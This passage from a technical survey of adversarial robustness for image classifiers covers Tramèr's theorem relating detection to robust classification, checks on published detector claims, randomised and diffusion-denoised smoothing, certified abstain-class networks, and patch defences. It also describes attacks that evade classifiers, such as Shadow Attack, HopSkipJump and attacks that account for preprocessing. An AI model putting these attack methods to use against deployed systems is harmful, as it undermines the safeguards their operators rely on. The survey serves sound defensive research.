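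The verifier looks less favourable in a rough comparison with an adversarially trained classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks reached the chosen class at least 96.4% of the time, and 57.23% of those successes passed the verifier. The system's robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most about 42%, and an attacker free to choose any wrong class could probably lower it further. Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, the same type of network, kept 48.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget without rejecting anything. The verifier's advantage is on clean images, where it allows the use of a more accurate classifier, but the system has to run two networks and rejects about one clean image in eighteen.

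## Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, the option to abstain at most doubles the size of the perturbation a classifier can withstand. This limits how much easier detecting an attack can be than resisting it, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture, while a robust classifier has to work out what the picture showed before the attacker changed it.

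He illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers and has a robust accuracy of 90% at L∞ 4/255. Defence B may abstain, and has a robust accuracy with rejection of 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the claim for A, because the best classifier trained without extra images reached only about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. They would have found B harder to judge, since detectors had no comparable record of results. According to the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for computing time.

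### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector here means a whole system that returns either a label or an abstention. Write R_adv for the ordinary robust risk, which is one minus robust accuracy. From any detector f_det, Tramèr builds a classifier f_clf that always answers and satisfies

$$R^{\varepsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) \;\le\; R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})$$

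The classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the submitted picture x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a picture x of a cat and a detector that withstands every change to x of up to 8/255. The detector labels x itself "cat", and for any picture within 8/255 of x it either says "cat" or abstains. Now an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to make x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is "cat". If it abstains, the search in step 2 must find something, because x lies within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different accepted picture x′ first. But the triangle inequality says that going from x to x′ directly is no longer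 than going through x̂:

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{4}{255}+\tfrac{4}{255} = \tfrac{8}{255}$$

So x′ is also within 8/255 of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label, and the answer is again "cat". The new classifier can fail at 4/255 only on images where the detector fails at 8/255. It also loses no accuracy on clean images, because it uses the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

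The search makes this classifier impractical. Each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to try. A gradient-based search would be fast, but it might not find an accepted picture. For the cat above, any accepted picture it did find would have the right label.

The same argument is standard in coding theory. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Two flipped bits can't turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one error by choosing the nearest codeword. In Tramèr's comparison, clean images are the codewords and the attacker's perturbation is the noise, so a system can detect changes twice as large as it can undo.

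Limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors, provided they hold however much computing power the classifier has. For some artificial tasks, for example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By the theorem, any detector with the same clean accuracy must do just as badly at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

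### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse starts from a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and makes it abstain if any picture within ε/2 of the input gets a different label. This is the rule behind CPR, the method by Chen and colleagues from the previous section, with the distance set to ε/2.

An attack of size ε can't make this rule accept a wrong label, because the picture halfway between the original and the attacked version still gets the correct label. Tramèr also states this result for any metric, but the proof depends on that halfway picture. One always exists under the L2 and L∞ norms, but not under every metric.

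Turning a classifier into a detector this way lowers clean accuracy. The detector labels a clean image correctly only if the classifier gives that same label to every image within ε/2, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 66% robust accuracy at ε/2 becomes a detector that labels 66% of clean images correctly and rejects or mislabels the rest.

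Practical versions replace the exhaustive search with something that takes less computation, such as a mathematical bound on the classifier's outputs. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a method that is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within the budget but may also flag some clean images.

CPR uses ten steps of PGD instead. On CIFAR-10 it searches only within 0.0055 of the input, or about 1.4/255, because Chen and colleagues wanted to reject no more than about 5% of correctly classified clean images. By the argument above, even with a perfect search of that size, the classifier would need to be robust to 6.6/255 to withstand attacks of 8/255. With a search of 4/255 it would need robustness only to 4/255, so keeping coverage high loses most of the factor of two.

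An attacker can also target the PGD search that CPR uses to decide whether to reject an image. Chen and colleagues looked for images that get the same confident wrong label both at the input and at the point where the search ends, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the search. Under a combination of such attacks at 8/255, CPR had a robust accuracy with rejection of 57.1%, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network.

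### Checking published claims

Nobody can run the classifier from the first construction, but researchers can use it to check a detector's claimed results. If those results imply a classifier far better than any known, then either the designers made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or the claim is wrong. Tramèr takes this idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose list of signs that a mathematical proof is wrong includes a method that seems to give a much stronger result than its authors discuss.

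Many papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with rejection, so Tramèr estimates it from other error rates. With FRR as the false rejection rate, FNR as the share of attacks the detector misses and R as the error rate on clean images,

$$1-R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \;\ge\; 1-(\mathrm{FRR}+\mathrm{FNR}+R)$$

A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for example, had a clean error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, missed at most 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4.0 and rejected at most 20% of clean images. These rates add up to at most 44%, so at least 56% of images have none of the three failures. The true share could be higher, because the sum counts an image twice if it fails in two ways.

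Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, two of them on two datasets each. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a leading classifier at half the distance:

| Detector | Images | Distance | Claimed accuracy with rejection (at least) | Classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Digits | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma, Li | Digits | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | Digits | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
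| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
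| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for their detector at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best one at the time reached 30%. Only the claims for Roth's and Jha's detectors were within what classifiers could already achieve. The other 12 exceeded it, though Yu's did so by only two points and Feinman's by only seven.

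Most of these designers had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and Tramèr treats those results as if they were the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues did try adaptive attacks, but the attacks can't have been strong enough. On handwritten digits they allowed an L2 change of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change can often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector can reject while still accepting ordinary 8s.

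Before the survey appeared in 2022, other researchers had already broken at least five of the 12 suspicious detectors (those by Grosse, Feinman, Hendrycks and Gimpel, Xu, and Yu) with the attacks described in earlier sections. For those five, the check's results match what attackers had found but did not predict it. The check is useful in practice because it takes a few minutes, whereas a good adaptive attack can take weeks to build.

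The result of the check also depends on how good classifiers are at the time. Three of the CIFAR-10 claims still look implausible beside the leading RobustBench model, which has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Lee's claim implies 81% at 10/255 and Li's implies 80% at 13/255, even though both budgets are larger. Ma and Liu's implies 96% at 2/255, which is above the RobustBench model's 93.68% on clean images. But Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim, which implies 68% at 1/255, would no longer stand out, because the best robust classifier in the compression tests described earlier kept 70.7% accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

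Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector's claimed robustness is real, since even a modest claim can be wrong. CPR passes easily because its 57.1% at 8/255 implies only 57.1% at 4/255. CPR's result at 8/255 is also well below that of the leading RobustBench model at the same budget, and that model never abstains.

### Certified results

Weak attacks can't inflate the results of certified systems, because a proof covers every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr compared a certified detector from *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) with a certified classifier from 2020. On CIFAR-10, the detector reached 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the classifier reached 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the detector reached 32% and the classifier 33%. The detector thus performed about as well as the classifier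 did at half the budget, which is very close to the factor of two that the theorem allows. At the same budget of 8/255, abstention raised accuracy by only about four points, from 33% to 37%.

The match is probably less significant than it seems. As Tramèr points out, unlimited computing does help with certification, because one could certify any robust classifier by checking every picture within the perturbation budget. So with unlimited computing, it would not be surprising if a certified detector implied a much better certified classifier.

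The two measures may also differ. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave the detector several "abstain" classes. At 16/255, their verified error was 62.81%, lower than their clean error of 66.25%. Tramèr's definition makes this impossible because it counts every error on a clean image. It can happen in their tests because an image passes verification if the network always returns the right label or abstains, even if it abstains on the clean version. They say the original detector used the same condition, so its 37% and 32% may be too high for a strict comparison.

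Both detectors also reject or mislabel most clean images. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a clean error of 55.6% at 8/255 and 66.37% at 16/255.

### How far the argument reaches

A factor of two in distance can make a large difference. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for L2 attacks kept 66% accuracy at a distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. The second construction would turn it into a detector with 66% robust accuracy with rejection at 1.7, where the classifier alone keeps between 10% and 30%. Abstaining could therefore more than double the share of images that withstand the attack, if a designer could carry out the search and accept losing a third of the clean images. Although "nearly as hard" fairly describes the theorem, it is a poor reason to give up on abstention.

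The factor can't be improved in general. Chen and colleagues proved that, for two classes, on some simple datasets no detector does better than the second construction.

The first construction needs a true metric, which some attacks don't have. An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture whose pixels the attacker may change completely, like a sticker on a road sign. Suppose a detector withstands any single patch of 50 pixels. An attacker puts a patch of 25 pixels in one corner, and the search then changes another 25 pixels in the opposite corner to find an accepted picture. The result differs from the original in two separate places, so the detector's guarantee doesn't cover it and the proof fails.

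Abstaining can also help more when something other than distance limits the attacker. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Balcan and colleagues about attacks that can change the network's features only within a random subspace. Classifiers that always answer are provably vulnerable to these attacks, but a classifier can withstand them by abstaining when an input is too far from its nearest training example.

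The theorem's largest gap is computing time, because it doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for which no fast, robust classifier exists. Tramèr doubts that extra computing would give classifiers the robustness they lack on ordinary photographs, because the shortage seems to be of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones, and the theorem's construction gives the classifier no more training images than the detector had. The classifier also uses its unlimited computing only after it receives the image. Croce and colleagues tested defences of that kind in 2022, and none of them improved on fixed models.

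This is a reasonable argument for distrusting simple detectors, but it is not a proof, because limits on an attacker's computing power can matter. For some artificial tasks, Garg and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that are safe from any attacker with realistic computing power, although no classifier is safe from an unlimited one. They used digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Tramèr's definition would treat such a system as broken because it counts every perturbation that exists, including those that no real attacker could find.

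Later theory has tried to account for limits on computing power. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) argued that detecting attacks and correcting for them are equivalent in classification even when the attacker and defender both have limited computing resources. A much revised version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), lets the attacker submit any input, not only slightly altered ones. It proves that when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all the weaker defenders or a defence that works against all the weaker attackers.

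The defence in that proof publishes one classifier and keeps a second system private. To decide whether to flag an input, it tosses a secret coin and checks either whether the second system flags the input or whether the two labels disagree. The disagreement check is close to the agreement rule for ensembles, and it relies on each input having only one correct label, so that if two labels disagree, at least one is wrong. The proof doesn't extend to tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text. For one artificial task of that kind, Gluch and colleagues show that a defence which computes after seeing the input can be robust when no fixed model within the same training budget is. Their proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and they did not test the idea on images.

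## Abstention with a mathematical guarantee

A better attack could lower most of the robustness figures given so far, but not certified ones. In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only method that had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, and its standard procedure includes a rule for abstaining.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the submitted picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network f, and returns the label with the most votes. In the limit of infinitely many copies, this gives the smoothed classifier

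$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

The noise η is heavy. When colour values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation σ of 0.5 is about 128 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The designer therefore has to train f on noisy images or remove the noise before classifying them.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same label for every picture within an L2 distance of

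$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here p is a lower confidence bound on the top label's share of the votes. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

The proof looks for the network that a given perturbation δ would hurt most. Among all networks that give the top label a share p, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the picture. Moving the picture by δ towards that boundary leaves the top label with a share of

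$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. The argument requires no other assumptions about f, so it covers every perturbation shorter than R, including any that EOT could find, a guarantee that the random transformations described earlier lack. For two classes, R is also the largest radius that the vote share alone can justify.

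### Two places to abstain

Nobody can compute the true vote share for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use one procedure to predict a label and another to certify it, and either can abstain.

The prediction procedure compares the two labels with the most votes, using the same coin-toss test as Liang and Samavi, and abstains if the split could be due to chance. The probability that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α, the error level the designer chose.

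Certification estimates the top label from a small first sample, then uses a larger second sample to compute p. It abstains if p is one half or less.

Suppose the second sample has 1,000 copies, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. If the top label gets 950 votes, p is about 0.925 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.44, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.72. The chance that sampling error has produced a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

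If the top label gets only 510 votes, p is about 0.46 and certification abstains. Whether prediction also abstains depends on the runner-up. If the runner-up has the other 490 votes, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 55% of the time, so prediction abstains. If the runner-up has at most 100, prediction returns the top label without a certificate.

Extra copies increase the radius slowly. With the share held at 95%, going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises the radius from 0.72 to 0.81. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000, because a finite sample can't rule out a small share of other labels.

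With σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of clean ImageNet images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Making a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while computing a certificate from 100,000 took 110 seconds.

### Removing the noise before the vote

The theorem holds for any f, so a designer can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as f. Salman and colleagues introduced this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020, using denoisers trained for the purpose. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used existing diffusion models instead. DiffPure also adds and removes noise, but it takes no vote from which to compute a certificate.

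A diffusion model shrinks the picture as it adds noise, so the designer has to find the step with the right ratio of noise to picture:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

Noise of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale is 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, which gives ᾱ = 0.5. The system multiplies the noisy copy by √ᾱ, denoises it and passes the result to the classifier.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown. Each figure uses the best noise level that the designers tried.

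| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Best earlier result at each radius | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser helps most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues' own results show an earlier method slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, although they claim to beat all earlier methods up to 2.0. They suspect that the denoiser generates features of the wrong class when the noise is very heavy.

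For this reason they run the diffusion model only once per copy. A single pass gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the usual multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and fills in detail that was not in the original. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single pass. With σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

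Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, accuracy after denoising was 60.1% with a model trained only on that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

Some of the improvement comes from extra data. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Further training on denoised images raised the CIFAR-10-only classifier to 63.8%, so a designer can make up the difference without extra data.

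Certification remains slow. On CIFAR-10, one A100 graphics processor handled 825 noisy copies a second, so the 100,000 copies needed for one certificate take about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. The 10,000 copies needed for one certificate would take over four hours if that time is for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is for a whole batch.

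*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) explains that this approach scales well because large pretrained classifiers are easier to obtain than classifiers trained to handle noise, and diffusion models are now strong enough denoisers. More recent work tries to adapt the process to each image, which is difficult because an attacker who changes the image may also change how the system adapts. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising over many steps and keeps a guarantee by using results from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output can depend on its input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to let the noise level vary between images.

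### Answering only with a certificate

The accuracies in the table come from unaltered test images, but a deployed system may receive an image that someone has already attacked. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) therefore distinguishes offline certification, which measures robustness on a test set, from online certification, which checks every submitted image and abstains if the check fails.

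The diffusion system with σ = 0.5 can be set to answer only when the radius at the submitted picture is at least 0.5. This works like the previous section's method for turning a classifier into a detector. An attacker must then move the picture by at least 1.0 to replace a correct answer that has a radius of 0.5 with a wrong answer that passes the check.

The figures that Carlini and colleagues report for this noise level imply the following guarantees against perturbations of up to 1.0, apart from sampling error:

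| Rule | Clean images answered correctly | Also never answered wrongly under attack | Always answered correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the winning label | 77.1% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Return it only with a radius of at least 0.5 | 67.8% | 67.8% | 38.1% |

The stricter rule raises certified robust accuracy with rejection by 13.5 points, but the share of images guaranteed to get an answer falls by 16.2 points. For 29.7% of images, the proof rules out a wrong answer but not an attack that forces the classifier to abstain.

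An attacker can force abstention even without the stricter rule. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to even, so that prediction often abstains. In the 950-vote example, a perturbation of 0.70 is within the radius of 0.72 but could reduce the top label's share to 51.6%, or about 516 of 1,000 votes. With a single rival, the top label needs about 553 votes, so prediction would usually abstain.

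A smaller radius does protect against forced abstentions. By the same formula, a perturbation shorter than 0.59 leaves the top label with a share of at least 60%, and the prediction procedure then almost always returns a label. The example therefore has a radius of 0.72 for wrong answers and about 0.59 for forced abstentions. Taking more copies brings the abstention radius closer to 0.72. Certified accuracy normally refers only to the radius for wrong answers.

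### Networks with abstain classes

Smoothing takes many forward passes, and its certificates hold only with high probability. The certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues avoids both problems by adding an "abstain" class to a network and computing limits on how far an attack can move the network's scores.

Let z_c be the score of class c, y the correct label and a the abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues write the condition for certifying an image against a wrong class k as

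$$\min_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max\big(z_y(\hat{x})-z_k(\hat{x}),\; z_a(\hat{x})-z_k(\hat{x})\big)\;\ge\;0$$

No attack within the budget can produce a wrong label if, under every permitted perturbation, either the correct class or the abstain class scores at least as high as every wrong class.

Computing the exact minimum is too slow for all but small networks, so the verifier uses a lower bound. Interval bound propagation replaces each value with the range it could take under attack and carries these ranges through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2u − 3v, where u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between −0.1 and 0.9. If the network sets negative values to zero, the range for the next layer is 0 to 0.9.

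The calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but it treats values that move together as if they were independent. For example, if two units both compute u, their difference is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. A loose bound can't create a false certificate, but it can prevent the verifier from certifying a safe image.

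The abstain class complicates verification because the winner may differ from one perturbation to another. Suppose the correct class leads class k by 1 + t and the abstain class leads it by 1 − t, where the attacker can set t anywhere from −2 to 2. Each lead can fall to −1, so bounding them separately cannot show that k always loses. But their average is always 1, so at least one is always positive. The verifier therefore searches for weights w that make a lower bound on the weighted average of the leads non-negative.

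Training combines three losses. Two cover the worst perturbation, using interval bounds instead of actual attacks. One of these rewards the correct label, and the other accepts either the correct label or an abstention. The third loss rewards the correct label on clean images. Giving it more weight improves clean accuracy but reduces the share of images that the verifier can certify.

Baharlouei and colleagues use several abstain classes because one may not cover every kind of adversarial example near the clean images. A network with one more layer and a single abstain class could in principle do the same, but the extra layer loosens the bounds. In a demonstration with 400 points, the verifier failed on 13 points with two abstain classes and on 21 with the extra layer.

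Adding abstain classes can make a network perform worse. In a shallow CIFAR-10 network with ten of them, several caught similar adversarial examples, and the network did worse than one with a single abstain class. The overlap probably arises because the loss requires only one abstain class to win, so a class that is already ahead gets most of the training and the others go largely unused. Baharlouei and colleagues prevent this by penalizing any abstain class whose average weight w over a batch of images falls below a set minimum. Four abstain classes worked best without the penalty, but any number from four to ten worked about equally well with it.

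The improvement was modest on a deeper network. PGD attacks with 100 steps at 8/255 succeeded on 60.29% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 63.63% for the detector with a single abstain class. Error on clean images rose slightly, to 56.44%. Even the deeper network had only six layers, four of them convolutional (they scan the picture with small filters), whereas smoothing can certify networks with far more layers.

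These certificates do nothing to prevent forced abstention, because the condition also holds when the abstain class wins under every perturbation.

### Covering each region in turn

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, needs a different kind of certificate. If the system covers the patch, the attacker can't influence the result. The patch's location is unknown, so the system makes many copies of the picture and covers a different region in each.

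*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) slides a 7 by 7 pixel square across an image of a handwritten digit to defend against a 5 by 5 patch. Because the square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, it covers the whole patch at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3 by 3 block. Each such block of predictions counts as a vote for a label only if all nine agree. If there are votes for more than one label, the system raises an alert.

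Suppose the classifier labels every covered copy of the clean digit correctly. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, the copy whose block covers it still gets the correct label. The attacker may change the labels of other copies but not that one, so the system either answers correctly or raises an alert. Forcing an alert is much easier, since the patch only has to change the label of one copy.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) uses fewer, larger masks and tries to recover the correct label. The masks must satisfy a coverage condition: for every permitted patch position, at least one mask covers the whole patch. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule for their size. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

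$$m = p + s - 1$$

Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and the patch is 32 by 32, about 2% of the image. With six mask positions in each direction, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64, so there are 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image. With three positions in each direction, there are nine masks, each 96 pixels wide and hiding 18%. Using fewer masks saves computing time but makes it more likely that a mask hides the object.

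PatchCleanser works in two rounds:

1. Classify one copy for each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask to it in turn, so that each new copy has two masks.
3. If all the two-mask versions of one of these copies keep its label, return that label. If no copy passes, return the majority label from the first round.

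The guarantee applies to an image if its clean version gets the correct label under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch and mask M covers it. If a first-round copy has a wrong label, adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label, so that copy fails step 3. The copy with only M has the correct label and keeps it under any second mask. The system therefore returns the correct label whether that label was in the majority or the minority in the first round.

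*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. On the certified images, such a patch can't block the answer, because the system returns the correct label instead of raising an alert. If a designer added an alert for any disagreement in the first round, a patch could block the answer by causing one.

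Certifying an image with 36 masks means classifying 666 masked copies, one for each mask and each pair of masks. Answering takes only 36 copies if they all get the same label, plus up to 36 more for each copy that differs from the majority. PatchCURE can reduce the computation by applying the masks to features partway through the network, so the earlier layers run only once. Each output of those layers must depend on only a small part of the picture, since otherwise a patch could affect features far outside the mask.

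*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improves the classifier's training, which matters because a single mistake under any pair of masks makes the certificate fail. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one picture, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for classifiers that return one label.

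### Attacks outside the certified set

The proof behind a mask certificate no longer applies if a patch is larger than the designer assumed, because it can extend beyond every mask, or if two patches are so far apart that one stays visible in every first-round copy. A mask certificate also does not protect against faint changes to the whole picture, and a smoothing certificate with a small L2 radius offers little protection against a patch.

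Smoothing radii are small compared with the usual L∞ budgets. An L2 radius would have to be 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on a 224-pixel ImageNet picture to cover every L∞ change of 8/255. The largest radii in the tests by Carlini and colleagues were 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. Brightening every colour value in an ImageNet picture by two levels out of 255 produces an L2 change of 3.04, which exceeds the larger radius.

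The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein published in 2020, exploits this limit. It makes smooth changes that resemble a shadow or a slight tint, so they can be large in L2 norm but hard to notice. The attack maximises the loss for the correct label while penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall colour shifts and unequal changes to the three colour channels. Against a smoothed classifier, it optimises over many noisy copies of the image so that the classifier chooses the wrong label by a wide margin.

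The theorem guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same label, so the resulting picture can receive a valid certificate for the wrong label. The rule that answers only when the certified radius is at least 0.5 may therefore accept it. A larger minimum radius would force the attacker to move the picture further into the wrong class, but would also make the system abstain on more clean images.

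## How much access an attack needs, and how a design is tested

Most of the attacks described so far use the model's weights. The owner of a deployed classifier usually keeps those secret, so an outside attacker has to use other models or the system's answers. The protection this gives depends on how closely a public model resembles the hidden one, how many queries the attacker can send and what each answer reveals.

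### Attacks without the weights

A transfer attack needs almost no contact with the target, unless the attacker trains the substitute network on the target's answers. According to *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), this works on small models such as digit classifiers, but much less well on larger models or when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

In a query attack, the attacker sends many versions of an image to the target and uses each answer to choose the next version. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores on either side of the current image. With u₁ to u_B as random directions, h as a small distance and L as the quantity to increase, such as the score of a wrong label, the estimate is

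$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{L(x+hu_b)-L(x-hu_b)}{2h}\,u_b$$

A classifier that returns only a label, without scores, can still be attacked. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and brings it closer to the original image while keeping the label wrong. The paper also applied the attack to two commercial models from Clarifai.

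HopSkipJump, a later attack, needs fewer queries because it estimates which way the decision boundary faces. Let φ be 1 if an image gets a wrong label and −1 otherwise. From an image on the boundary, the attacker takes small steps of length α in random directions and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x+\alpha u_b)\,u_b$$

Suppose an image has two pixels. Raising either pixel gives a wrong label, and lowering either gives the right one. The four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) then have φ values of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each direction by its φ value and averaging the results gives (0.5, 0.5), so raising both pixels moves the image further into the wrong class.

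The same attack applies unchanged to a system with an abstention rule. The attacker sets φ to −1 whenever the system abstains, so the search follows the edge of the region where the system accepts a wrong label. The search can start from an ordinary photograph of another class, which the system accepts. The rule still helps if it makes that region smaller or moves it further from the original image.

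The main drawback of these attacks is the number of queries they need. According to Li and colleagues, a single adversarial example takes thousands to hundreds of thousands, although the attacks often reach a 100% success rate.

### A hidden preprocessing step

Query attacks do much worse when the system changes the image before classifying it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, put common preprocessing steps in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked it using only its labels. The table gives the average L2 change that HopSkipJump needed to produce any wrong label, first when the attacker ignored the preprocessing and then when the attacker took it into account:

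| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits per colour value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior, a learned compressor | 25.1 | 15.8 |

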